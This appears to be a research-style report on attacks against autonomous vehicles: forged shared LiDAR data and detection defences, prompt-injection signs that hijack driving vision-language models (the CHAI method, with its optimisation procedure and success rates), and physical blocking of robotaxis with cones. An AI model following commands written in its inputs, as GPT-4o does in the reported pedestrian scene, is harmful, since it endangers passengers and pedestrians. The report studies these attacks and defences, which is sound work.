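The adversary also has to work fast, because a LiDAR typically completes a scan every 100 milliseconds. It must send its forgery before it knows what the other vehicles have sensed in the same scan, so Zhang and colleagues prepared each forgery from the previous scan and moved it to the target's new position. The feature-map attack took 89 milliseconds on average.

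### A valid signature on a false report

Security standards for vehicle messages rely on digital signatures, which show which participant sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that its content is true. In these attacks, the adversary controls a legitimate vehicle and alters the data before the vehicle signs it, so the signature is valid.

Secure hardware could certify that an approved program had processed the data. Zhang and colleagues consider such hardware difficult to deploy and vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Even if it worked perfectly, it would still certify false data from a sensor that an attacker had manipulated with a laser, so the receiver has to check the content of the data.

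### Attacks on recorded drives

To test the attacks on real sensor data, Zhang and colleagues drove three cars with LiDAR around Mcity, a test track at the University of Michigan, and recorded eight five-second scenes. Afterwards, they applied the attacks to the recordings and fed the altered data into Baidu Apollo's driving software. The attacks succeeded in 79 to 95 per cent of frames, depending on the method and goal.

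In one scene, the victim was turning right and the adversary was more than 30 metres away. The false data showed a car crossing the victim's path in 76 per cent of frames, and Apollo stopped to give way. In another scene, the victim was pulling out of a parking space. The attack erased an approaching car for the first 45 of 50 frames, and Apollo reported a collision. False data can therefore change a driving system's decisions, but nobody has yet reported such an attack on vehicles while they were driving on a road.

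### Comparing free and occupied space

Zhang and colleagues' defence, Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), relies on the fact that the same patch of road cannot be both empty and occupied at once. Each vehicle uses its own LiDAR to divide the road into free, occupied and unknown areas and sends this map, about 10 kilobytes, to the others. The receiver merges the maps and compares them with the objects it has detected from the shared data. If *B* is the area inside the detected boxes, *F* the free area and *O* the occupied area, the suspicious areas are

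$$\varepsilon_{\text{false}} = B \cap F, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{missing}} = O \setminus B$$

The first contains boxes where a vehicle saw empty road, and the second contains solid objects without a box. The receiver ignores small mismatches because ordinary timing and position errors can cause them. An adversary can send a false map as well as false sensor data, so the receiver trusts its own map over all others.

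Zhang and colleagues report that CAD detected 91.5 per cent of attacks with a false-alarm rate below 3 per cent, although their breakdown by attack type shows only 81 to 84 per cent. On the Mcity recordings, the alarm came an average of 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking. A car at 30 mph travels 20 metres in that time, which leaves only 5 metres to spare if it needs 15 metres to brake. CAD is less precise with small objects, and the false-alarm rate rose by about 12 percentage points when the targets were pedestrians.

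The check fails where no honest vehicle can see. In the simulated scenes, honest vehicles' maps covered 95.6 per cent of the area within 30 metres of the victim, but those scenes had several connected vehicles close together. Suppose instead that one car in ten shares sensor data and that five cars besides the sender have a view of the disputed spot. The chance that at least one of them can confirm or contradict the sender is

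$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^5 \approx 0.41$$

This limit is hard to avoid because shared data is most useful for places the receiver cannot see. In the parked van example, the car that reports the pedestrian may be the only one that has detected them. Ignoring unconfirmed reports would remove much of the benefit of sharing, but braking for them would let any participant make the receiver brake.

Later attacks exploit these blind areas deliberately. *GCP* (2025) describes an adversary that uses the victim's messages to work out where the victim sees poorly, then concentrates false data there. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) extends this kind of attack to an adversary that cannot query the victim's model.

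### Moving a real car by half a metre

Errors in blind areas often have little effect on driving. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) point out in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* that most such areas are far from the victim. In their example, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres away. (The space behind a parked van is an exception.) Their attack, PosePert, instead slightly changes the apparent position of a real car that the victim can see.

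CAD tolerates a mismatch of up to about 2.7 square metres. A false car four metres long and 1.8 metres wide on an empty road creates a mismatch of 7.2 square metres, which is easy to detect. Moving a real car of that size half a metre sideways creates a mismatch of only 4 × 0.5 = 2 square metres, which is within the tolerance. If the shift grows over successive frames, the tracker records a sideways drift, and the prediction software forecasts a lane change.

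Honest vehicles report the car's true position, so the adversary's data has to outweigh theirs. PosePert computes the features of a car at the false position, multiplies them by up to three, and corrects them with a small neural network. In tests on three fusion models, with 300 simulated cases each, it placed the car close to the intended position (an overlap above 0.5) 75 to 94 per cent of the time.

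The effect on the predicted path was less consistent. With shifts of at most half a metre over three frames, the predicted path came within three metres of the victim in 19 to 50 per cent of simulated scenes. On sensor data from real vehicles, it did so in only 7 to 11 per cent.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao also ran closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator. In 12 runs they moved a car from the next lane towards the victim's lane, and the victim braked unnecessarily in nine, losing about half its speed within a second on average. In ten other runs they moved a stopped car out of the victim's lane, and the victim braked late in four. In the worst of these it was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left before impact. With so few runs, the true rates are very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 43 to 95 per cent for unnecessary braking and 12 to 74 per cent for late braking.

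CAD detected only 5 to 13 per cent of the small shifts when set to a threshold that also flags 5 per cent of genuine data. Several defences that compare whole feature maps did no better than chance, because the attack alters less than 0.3 per cent of the map. Zhang, Zhang and Mao therefore propose PoseGuard, which compares the vehicles' features only around objects that could affect the receiver's path. It detected 58 to 84 per cent of the attacks in simulated scenes and about half in the real recordings.

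PoseGuard mainly detects the amplified numbers, so an adaptive adversary could often avoid detection by not amplifying them. Without amplification or the correcting network, the single-frame attack still succeeded in 42 to 68 per cent of the simulated cases, while PoseGuard detected only 9 to 15 per cent. A simpler remedy would be for the receiver to ignore shared data about any object it can see well enough itself. That would stop this attack, but nobody yet has a reliable way to decide when a vehicle's own view is good enough without also discarding useful data about hidden objects.

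### Looking for an honest subset

A receiver can also try to identify honest senders instead of checking individual objects. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ROBOSAC, which first detects objects from the receiver's own data alone. It then adds data from a randomly chosen subset of senders and detects objects again. If the two results are similar enough, the receiver accepts the subset. Otherwise it draws another, and after a set number of failures it relies on its own sensors.

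Suppose that one of five senders is lying and the receiver wants two honest partners. There are ten possible pairs, and six of them exclude the liar, so a random pair is honest with probability 0.6. The probability of finding at least one honest pair in *N* independent draws is

$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.6)^N$$

Five draws give 98.98 per cent and six give 99.6 per cent, so six draws are enough for 99 per cent. Li and colleagues use a slightly different formula. With a proportion *η* of liars and *s* partners, they calculate

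$$P = 1 - \big[1 - (1-\eta)^s\big]^N$$

which treats each choice within a subset as independent. For a pair this gives a probability of 0.64 per draw and a requirement of five draws, a minor difference. The error grows with the size of the subset. To find four honest partners among the same five senders, the formula requires nine draws for 99 per cent. But only one of the five possible groups of four excludes the liar, so nine draws actually succeed 87 per cent of the time. In Li and colleagues' experiment they succeeded 89 per cent of the time.

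The experiment used one simulated intersection with six vehicles and 100 frames. The table shows the detector's average precision when one of the five senders sends false data, except in the last row.

| Data the receiver uses | Average precision |
|---|---|
| All senders, no defence | 39.7% |
| Its own sensors only | 63.5% |
| Three partners chosen by ROBOSAC, up to seven draws | 77.3% |
| Five honest senders, no attack | 81.3% |

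Without a defence, the receiver was much worse off than if it had ignored the other vehicles. ROBOSAC recovered most of the benefit of sharing, but each draw takes 27 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card. Li and colleagues had 200 milliseconds per frame, enough for nearly seven draws. Ten frames a second would leave time for about three, and the chance of finding an honest pair would fall to 94 per cent. If the same vehicles stay together, the receiver can save time by keeping the partners it has already accepted, but an adversary could behave honestly during the check and start lying afterwards.

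Li and colleagues acknowledge that ROBOSAC assumes an attack will cause large errors in the output. The PosePert attack does not cause large errors, and in Zhang, Zhang and Mao's tests ROBOSAC detected it no more often than chance. ROBOSAC also compares the combined result with the receiver's own view, and a real pedestrian hidden behind a van changes that result just as a false one does. A strict threshold therefore rejects useful information, while a loose one admits false objects. *CP-Guard+* (2025) examines feature maps directly, which avoids a separate round of object detection for each subset.

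### When several senders lie

Subsets containing only honest senders become rarer as more senders transmit false data. The table gives exact values for a receiver searching for a pair of honest senders among five. The last column assumes that the receiver never tests the same pair twice.

| Liars among five senders | Chance that a random pair is honest | Random draws for 99% | Most tests needed without repeats |
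|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 30% | 13 | 8 |
| 3 | 10% | 44 | 10 |
| 4 | 0% | – | – |

ROBOSAC compares every subset of senders with the receiver's own view, so colluding senders cannot deceive it just by outnumbering the honest ones. A system that only checked whether senders agreed would be easier to deceive. If two of five senders collude, one of the ten possible pairs consists entirely of colluders, and their reports can match perfectly. The same danger remains in any area the receiver cannot see, where two senders who report the same false pedestrian appear to confirm each other independently.

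Colluding attackers can also weaken CAD by sending maps that contradict honest ones. The receiver marks the disputed areas as unknown unless it can see them itself, so it can check fewer places. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a second attacker reduced CAD's detection rate by 5 per cent on average. For PosePert, a second attacker raised the average overlap with the intended position from 0.53 to 0.62, and a third raised it only to 0.64. Those attackers targeted the same car but did not coordinate their data, so colluding attackers might achieve more.

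*GLST* (2026) tests defences against several attackers at once. LUCIA gives less weight to senders whose feature maps differ from those of the other senders, and it achieved an average precision of 85 per cent against a single attacker that hides its errors in blind areas. *GLST* reports that its own defence, which combines several consistency signals, remains more stable as the number of attackers grows.

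### How much vehicles share in 2026

Cars on the road already exchange warnings, but most sharing of sensor data is still at the demonstration stage. *Car2X vehicle-to-everything technology aims to reduce crashes in Europe* (Neacsu) describes a Volkswagen system in series production that warns drivers of hazards such as a broken-down vehicle around a bend. 5GAA (2026), an industry association for connected vehicles, describes a demonstration of merging radar data from several sources. 5GAA's *C-V2X continues to drive the automotive transformation* describes a first on-road demonstration by Valeo and Marben, in which two vehicles shared sensor data and triggered a warning about a pedestrian.

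The necessary radios are also uncommon. According to a market-research estimate from GII Korea, about 500,000 new passenger cars in China in 2024, or 2.21 per cent of the total, had factory-fitted C-V2X, a cellular standard for vehicle messages. GII Korea forecasts a share of more than 8 per cent by 2028. Cars with these radios do not necessarily share sensor data, so probably far fewer could receive a forged feature map.

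False warnings are therefore a more immediate threat than forged sensor data. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) lists impersonation, replay of old messages and invented hazard or congestion reports among the risks of vehicle communication. Signatures help against impersonation and timestamps help against replay, but neither stops a legitimate participant from reporting a hazard that does not exist. In a system like Volkswagen's, the warning goes to a human driver, who can look at the road before braking. A driverless vehicle that slowed automatically for such warnings would be unable to check them until the reported location was within range of its own sensors.

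## Written commands aimed at driving models that read text

Someone can send a false hazard warning by radio, or write one on a board and hold it up beside the road. The vision-language models in some newer driving systems can read both handwritten notices and standard signs, and they may follow a notice's instructions.

### Why a driving system reads the words around it

Developers use these models mainly for scenes too rare to learn from driving data alone. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the American robotaxi operator Waymo, gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes may be clear, so a system that looked only for obstacles might drive past, but a model with general knowledge can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds the example of a police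 officer directing traffic by hand after a collision.

The same flexibility makes the model easier to mislead. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe a vision-language model as

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big)$$

where *f_v* converts the camera image *I* into internal numbers, *f_t* does the same for the operator's written instruction *p* (the prompt), and the language model *f_l* combines the two and writes the answer *y*. Both inputs end up in the same internal space, and nothing in this design marks one as an order and the other as scenery. A model trained to follow written instructions may therefore also follow those it finds in the picture. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

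Unlike a sticker attack, which makes an image model misread a sign, a prompt injection works when the model reads the words correctly but follows them when it should not. More accurate reading does not remove this weakness and may increase it.

### How CHAI chooses a sign

CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", is a method for designing signs with written commands aimed at driving models that read text. The adversary can place a sign in the camera's view but cannot tamper with the vehicle or its software. The attack is black-box, but the adversary knows the prompt that the driving system gives its model and can query the model beforehand.

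In the first stage, a second language model proposes short commands, learns which ones changed the target's answer, and proposes more. This reduces the whole vocabulary to a short list *D*, limited to ten entries in the experiments. In the second stage, an optimiser chooses the words *w* from that list together with the sign's appearance *θ*, which for driving means its colours:

$$\max_{w \in D,\;\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[f\big(p,\, g(I_i; w, \theta)\big) = y_i^{t}\Big]$$

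Here *g* inserts the sign into image *I_i*, *y_i^t* is the answer the adversary wants, and the bracket equals 1 when the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise. The optimiser tries random combinations, keeps the best and then samples more often near them. The same sign has to work in many views, as a printed pattern does.

Burbano and colleagues report that a sign's wording generally matters more than its appearance. The gap was clearest for a drone searching for a police car and smaller in driving. With GPT-4o, signs telling the car to proceed worked 58 per cent of the time when only the colours were optimised and the wording was picked at random from a list, 66 per cent when only the wording was optimised, and 84 per cent when both were.

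### What the 81.8 per cent measures

The driving test used DriveLM, a research system that takes six camera views, prompts a vision-language model with a series of questions about them, and derives a high-level action such as braking or turning. Burbano and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and with InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model. They chose street photographs from the nuScenes dataset in which a wrong command could cause a collision, and inserted the signs digitally. Because the models' answers vary, they ran each unaltered scene eleven times and treated the most frequent answer as the normal one.

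UC Santa Cruz, where most of the research team works, announced "81.8% success on driverless cars" in *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026). The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* attributes the same figure to attacks on DriveLM. The study tested GPT-4o on edited photographs, not in a moving car, and 81.8% is the share of cases in which the model output the action the attacker wanted. The figure also appears to combine several goals, including needless stops and dangerous commands to proceed or turn.

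The table gives this share for both models. SceneTAP, an earlier method, designs a separate sign for each image, so the team could not test it on new images.

| Model and images | No sign | SceneTAP | CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, images used to design the sign | 6.2% | 55.7% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o, new images | 2.1% | – | 81.9% |
| InternVL2.5 8B, images used to design the sign | 29.4% | 47.7% | 54.7% |
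| InternVL2.5 8B, new images | 33.1% | – | 51.3% |

InternVL often gave the adversary's answer without any sign, so its success rate overstates the effect of the attack. If every such error would also have occurred with the sign present, the share of the remaining cases that the sign changed is

$$\frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

where *a* is the rate with the sign and *b* the rate without it. On the design images this gives 81 per cent for GPT-4o and 36 per cent for InternVL. On new images InternVL's share falls to 27 per cent, and the reported spread of about 15 points around each of its two rates makes even that uncertain.

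Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to GPT-4o's better text recognition. If so, a more capable model can be easier to command, but two models are too few to establish a trend. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested 20 written attacks on models that plan a robot arm's movements. The attacks succeeded 27 per cent of the time against GPT-4o, 29 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5 per cent against Qwen3-VL-32B. Susceptibility therefore varies widely between models, though these rates may not apply to driving because a robot arm's workspace is very different from a street.

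### The pedestrians were in the model's answers

In one DriveLM scene, people are crossing in front of the car. Without the sign, GPT-4o recommended stopping to obey the traffic signal and avoid hitting pedestrians or other vehicles. With the sign in view, it recommended a left turn, which would have taken the car towards the pedestrians. Its answers to DriveLM's other questions still identified the pedestrians, vehicles and signals. It justified the turn by citing the traffic signal and road markings.

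That explanation suggests the model treated the adversary's sign as part of the official traffic control. A written explanation is not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, but the answers do show that the model's description of the scene still included the pedestrians. A sensor that detected them more clearly might not have changed the decision. In another example, a new sign produced a left turn even though a genuine stop sign was visible. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in individual scenes, so some bystanders might not understand the command.

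### A miniature car in a corridor

For a physical test, the researchers used a small robotic car with a front camera and put a second car in its way. They printed signs designed separately for each model and attached them to the second car or placed them beside it. The table shows how often each model ordered the first car to proceed.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside the obstacle |
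|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one case, GPT-4o identified the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision if it moved forward, but then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. The signs worked despite changes in light, position and viewing angle. The team describes the evaluation as a set of photographs taken under these conditions, so the percentages are probably based on commands rather than crashes. The comparison without an attack had no sign, and a sign with unrelated text would have been a better control.

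Burbano and colleagues also tested a conventional adversarial patch on the drone-landing task, using a third model. A patch covering 5.5 per cent of the image raised the rate of unsafe choices from zero to 10 per cent, and one covering 64 per cent raised it to 40 per cent. Readable words were much more effective for their size, although the patch and CHAI results come from different models.

No one has publicly demonstrated the attack on a deployed robotaxi. The driving results come from general-purpose models not specially trained for driving, still photographs and a miniature car. The only closed-loop test was a simulated drone landing, in which a sign diverted the drone to the hazardous roof in 92 per cent of runs. The tests on new images did not measure whether a sign designed for one model works on another, which matters because outsiders usually cannot query the model inside a commercial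 vehicle.

### What language models do in commercial vehicles

The risk in a commercial vehicle depends on how much control its language model has. Waymo wrote in August 2026 that its vision-language model supplies "hints" about unusual scenes, but is too slow for real-time control and lacks sufficient spatial awareness on its own. A separate path combines camera, LiDAR and radar data for immediate reactions, and a validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

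A diagram in Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows the language model passing these hints to the "world decoder" as internal representations rather than only as text. The decoder also receives the fused sensor data and produces driving actions. Waymo's cars run smaller models trained to imitate the large ones, and Waymo says their structure mirrors the original. An injected command could therefore influence a proposed path without the model writing it out as a sentence, but it would still have to outweigh the sensor data and pass validation.

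Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, describes a stricter separation in *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026). Its model gives the planner structured guidance but does not output paths, and formal safety layers control safety-critical decisions. Neither Waymo nor Mobileye reports in these documents how its system responds to misleading signs.

Some driver-assistance systems give such models a more direct role by using vision-language-action models (VLAs), which also output driving actions. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto released one in August 2025, according to 42how's *How Is LI Auto Revolutionizing EV Safety with VLA and AES?* (2025), and News18a reports a rollout of version 2.0 to nearly one million users. A human supervises these cars and can override a wrong manoeuvre if there is time.

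It is less clear whether Alpamayo, a family of open VLA models from the chip maker NVIDIA, runs in production cars. Electrek reported that the Mercedes-Benz CLA would be the first production car with Alpamayo's reasoning capabilities, as a supervised "Level 2+" system. Converge Digest says that developers use Alpamayo to train smaller production models and do not run it directly in vehicles. Both accounts could be true if the CLA runs one of these smaller models. NVIDIA says the CLA's driving software combines an end-to-end AI system with a parallel classical safety system.

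Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, and that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since some of its competitors use such systems, but it is still relevant to written commands. A vehicle with no separate check has nothing to stop a bad instruction once the model accepts it.

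### Why not cover up the text?

The simplest defences are to instruct the model to ignore all writing in the scene, or to find the text with character-recognition software and cover it before the model receives the image. Either would remove the command, but would also remove much of the information a driver needs. SMM mentions bus lanes with time restrictions and school zones among the complex scenes that Li Auto's software has to interpret. Road-closure notices and temporary stop signs also depend on text.

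A vehicle could recognise a standard stop sign by its shape and compare it with a map. A handwritten detour sign put up after a water main bursts contains a direct command, but it has no standard shape or wording and isn't on any map. A malicious sign can look exactly the same. Burbano and colleagues raise this problem in their 2026 presentation, asking how a system can determine which signs are legitimate when not all signs are static.

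*Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of body-worn cameras, instead proposes a selective filter called TaCo-Guard. It uses a language model to score each piece of text for signs of malicious intent and blurs any that scores above 0.7. This preserves more harmless text, but even a small error rate would cause problems on a road. Although most vehicles may never encounter a malicious sign, one that reads 2,000 pieces of text a day would lose 20 genuine ones if the filter wrongly blurred 1 per cent.

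*ReasonBreak* (2026) notes that defences for driving VLAs remain largely unexplored, and offers a program that standardises spelling, spacing and punctuation. The program is fast and makes attacks that corrupt the model's text input less successful, but it would not stop a correctly spelled command on a sign, which would pass through unchanged.

Authentication would require trusted signs to carry proof of their origin. UC Santa Cruz lists this among the team's future research. It might work for permanent signs or planned roadworks, but a police officer or a resident warning of a hole in the road would have no such proof. The CHAI study points out that authentication relies on a closed group of trusted people, which a public street does not have.

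### Treating a sign as evidence

A vehicle can instead treat writing as a claim about the road and weigh it against everything else it knows. If *H* is the claim, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{text})}{P(\neg H \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid H)}{P(\text{text} \mid \neg H)}$$

If the sensors show people on a crossing, the odds that the way is clear might be 1 to 10,000. A notice that is 100 times more likely to appear when the way is clear raises those odds only to 1 to 100, so the car should still wait. The odds that a road is closed might be 1 to 1,000 before the car sees a closure notice across the lane. If such a notice is 10,000 times more likely to appear on a closed road than on an open one, the odds rise to 10 to 1, and the car should not enter. Adversaries weaken this method by making false notices more common, which lowers the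 factor of 10,000.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tests a related idea without explicit probabilities. Its program checks whether a sign is relevant and helpful before the model acts on it. In one edited street scene, an unprotected model followed an instruction to turn that was written on an advertising billboard. In another, it drove past a genuine road-closure sign. The program corrected both errors. These two examples don't establish a success rate, but they show that a defence has to make the model give some signs more weight as well as ignore others.

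The judge may also be a language model that reads the adversary's text, so an attacker could adapt the text to mislead it too. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection can probably never be completely ruled out, because language models cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones.

### A check that cannot read

An independent collision check does not need to make that distinction. Let *S* be the set of manoeuvres that are safe according to the measured positions and predicted paths of other road users, calculated without any scene text. The vehicle then carries out the model's proposal *a* only if

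$$a \in S$$

and otherwise brakes or follows another safe path. In the DriveLM example, the check would reject the left turn because pedestrians occupied the path. The sign would still have deceived the model, but the car would not have turned.

If a sign produces a dangerous proposal with probability *q*, and the check misses a fraction *m* of such proposals, the chance that the vehicle carries one out is *qm*. With *q* at 0.82 and *m* at one in 1,000, that chance is about one in 1,200. The estimate depends on an accurate value of *m*, which has to be measured in the kind of scene an adversary would choose rather than in ordinary traffic.

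The check on a planned path must also be independent of the language model's output. In Waymo's 2025 account, the decoder that receives this output generates both the vehicle's path and signals for validating that path. Waymo does not explain how heavily its validation layer relies on those signals. If an injected command altered both, the check might accept a path it should reject. A check based directly on LiDAR and radar measurements would avoid this weakness but would still be vulnerable to attacks on those sensors.

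Even a fully independent check does not block some written commands. A false detour down an empty street breaks no physical limit and may break no traffic law. If a notice makes the car stop in its lane, the check detects no collision ahead and does not intervene. A rule that scene text may make the vehicle more cautious but never less would block false permission to proceed, but a handwritten notice could still make the car stop.

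## Robotaxis immobilised by cones, boxes and crowds

In Denver in autumn 2026, a man repeatedly stopped Waymo robotaxis with his car and traffic cones. He would pull his Toyota Corolla up in front of a robotaxi, get out, place orange cones around it and throw eggs at it. He used the cones "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving", according to a police report quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. Sometimes he threw the eggs from his driver's seat. According to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*, he sometimes left the cones in place afterwards.

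The count of about 30 incidents comes from a Waymo investigator, who gave it to a Denver detective. Waymo sought charges in seven cases. It had opened its Denver service only that September, with a little over 100 vehicles.

Reports differ on the cost. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, gives a total of roughly $2,000 for seven incidents in October, or less than $300 each. Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, gives $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, which would total at least $5,600 for seven. Waymo had to take each car out of service for cleaning.

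The Denver District Attorney's Office first called the matter civil. Its spokesman said there had been no damage and so, in the office's view, no crime. He later said the office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the city attorney to find a legal way to stop the man. On 3 December, Stumpf reported in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that officials were still investigating and had not charged anyone.

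### Recorded attacks on robotaxis

Hostility towards Waymo's cars began before the company launched its driverless service in most cities. 9to5Google's *Unhappy Arizona residents slashing Waymo tires, derailing self-driving cars, more* reports at least 21 attacks in Arizona from 2017 onwards. In one, a man with a handgun tried to scare a safety driver.

In 2023, the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel showed that it could disable a robotaxi without breaking anything. The group, which opposed the expansion of Waymo and its competitor Cruise, posted a video of cars stopped by a traffic cone on the bonnet (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). KQED, a local broadcaster, called the campaign "largely non-destructive".

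Later incidents were more violent. In February 2024 a crowd celebrating Chinese New Year in San Francisco vandalised a Waymo that had stopped in the middle of the street and set it on fire. A company spokesperson said the car had no riders aboard (Fortune, 2024). In June 2025 people smashed and burned several Waymos during protests in Los Angeles, but no riders or employees were harmed (Fortune, 2025). That September, people climbed on Waymos in San Francisco's Marina District in the early hours, and at one point three of the cars had stalled (Wang, 2025).

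Some attackers have trapped passengers too. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men in San Francisco who stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number while she shouted at them to move. In January 2026, a man angry about robots trapped a Waymo and its passengers for about six minutes. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car* argues that this episode exposed a weakness in the social side of driving rather than in its mechanics.

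None of these incidents involved a patterned sign, a laser or a false satellite signal, but someone may still have tried such an attack on a vehicle in public service. These are well-publicised cases, not the result of a systematic search of incident records, and those records are better at capturing visible harm. The OECD's *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, counts the slashed tyres as an incident because the cars were damaged while in use. Waymo once reported to California's motor vehicle department that a cyclist had touched a stationary car and fallen over. It was unclear whether the bicycle had hit the car, but a media report had alleged a crash and the cyclist had influenced the driving. A car that braked briefly for a false LiDAR object and then drove on might leave no public record.

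### How a correct detection leads to a stop

In the Denver incidents, the adversary exploited what the vehicle does after a correct detection, whereas most attacks in the earlier sections make the vehicle detect or predict something false. The cones were real, and it was reasonable for the car not to drive into them. According to Cuthbertson, the software treats a cone as an active construction hazard that the car cannot pass.

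A cone placed on the car itself could stop it by blocking its view as well as by looking like roadworks. Tangermann writes that protesters paralyse the cars by obstructing their cameras, and prosecutors say that a man in San Francisco put a cone on a Waymo's sensors in July 2025.

A simple decision rule shows why waiting can last so long. Let *p* be the probability that moving off now would cause a collision, *C_hit* the cost of that collision and *C_wait* the cost of waiting one more second. The car should wait whenever

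$$p > \frac{C_{wait}}{C_{hit}}$$

If a robotaxi's planner weights a collision as a million times worse than a one-second delay, a one-in-a-million risk of collision is enough to keep the car still. Driving forward with a man standing at the bumper carries a much higher risk, so the car waits. A second later he is still there, and the same calculation keeps it waiting. Each decision is reasonable, but together they can let him hold the car for as long as he likes. A human driver might reverse, argue with the man or, if the obstacle were a cone, get out and move it.

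Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) named this kind of attack "semantic denial of service" in *Too Afraid to Drive*, a study of planning software. The attack changes a normal driving decision into an overly cautious one, so that the vehicle fails to complete its journey or is badly delayed. "Semantic" means that the failure lies in the driving decision, while the program itself runs normally. The study excluded objects placed directly ahead, because any competent driver would stop for them, and looked for cases in which the software stopped although the road was clear. This section uses the term more broadly, to include cones and people directly in the vehicle's way.

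### What counts as a needless stop

To search for needless stops automatically, a program needs a definition of one. Wan and colleagues wrote a set of rules that they call planning invariants. Each one names a driving situation, limits on the surrounding objects and the behaviour that the planner should keep up within those limits. When the car is following a lane, for example, it should not stop if every static object is outside the road, every pedestrian is off the road with no intention of entering it, and every other vehicle is either behind the car or moving in a way that does not concern it:

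$$\bigwedge_{x \in O} \text{Harmless}(x) \;\rightarrow\; \neg\,\text{Stop}$$

Here *O* is the set of nearby objects, and the large symbol means the condition must hold for all of them. The researchers derived the limits from common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook.

The program PlanFuzz starts from a recorded moment in a simulated drive and adds objects at random. If a cardboard box lands in the lane, the program moves it to the nearest position outside the lane. It then gives vehicles and pedestrians lawful movements that do not lead towards the car's path. Static objects measure between half a metre and two metres in each dimension, and all objects are within 80 metres of the car.

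A genetic algorithm then repeatedly selects the arrangements that bring the planner closest to a needless stop, and alters and combines them. PlanFuzz measures closeness using the planner's code. Suppose the code declares a lane blocked when the free width falls below 2.11 metres. An arrangement that leaves 2.2 metres is closer to causing a stop than one that leaves 2.6, although the car drives on in both cases. A search based only on whether the car stopped could not rank these two arrangements.

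Wan and colleagues tested the planners from Baidu Apollo 3.0, Baidu Apollo 5.0 and Autoware.AI 1.14 using 40 simulated drives in eight kinds of situation. They gave the planners the true position, size and type of every object, so faulty perception could not cause a stop.

PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw. Replacing its guidance with random sampling raised the average to 208 seconds, and a general-purpose testing tool found nothing in 24 hours. The comparison somewhat favours PlanFuzz, because it included only starting scenes in which guided PlanFuzz had already found a flaw.

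### Nine flaws

The search found nine separate flaws, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. The Apollo flaws also exist in version 6.0, the latest at the time.

| Planner | Manoeuvre | What the adversary adds | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following a lane | Objects just outside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Changing lanes | Car following closely behind | Lane change abandoned |
| Apollo | Passing a blockage by using another lane | Vehicle or object in front of the blocking vehicle | Permanent stop |
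| Apollo | Passing a blockage by using another lane | Box beside the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Crossing at traffic lights | Person standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Crossing at traffic lights | Pedestrian leaving the intersection | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Apollo | Crossing at a stop sign | Bicycles parked off the road | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Objects outside the lane | Permanent stop |
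| Autoware | Following a lane | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |

The researchers checked each flaw by hand and report no false positives, but that result depends on accepting their definition of harmless. Few people would defend waiting for a parked bicycle. A person standing beside a crossing is a harder case, since he may be about to walk. A courteous driver might well wait a few seconds for him, but the software is flawed because it waits indefinitely.

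The cardboard boxes show how an ordinary safety margin can close an open road. Apollo keeps 0.4 metres between the car and any static object. Suppose a lane has width *W* and a box stands at a distance *g* outside each edge. With a margin *b*, the planner calculates a free width of *W* + 2*g* − 2*b*, and it considers the lane blocked if a car of width *w* does not fit. This happens when

$$g < b - \frac{W - w}{2}$$

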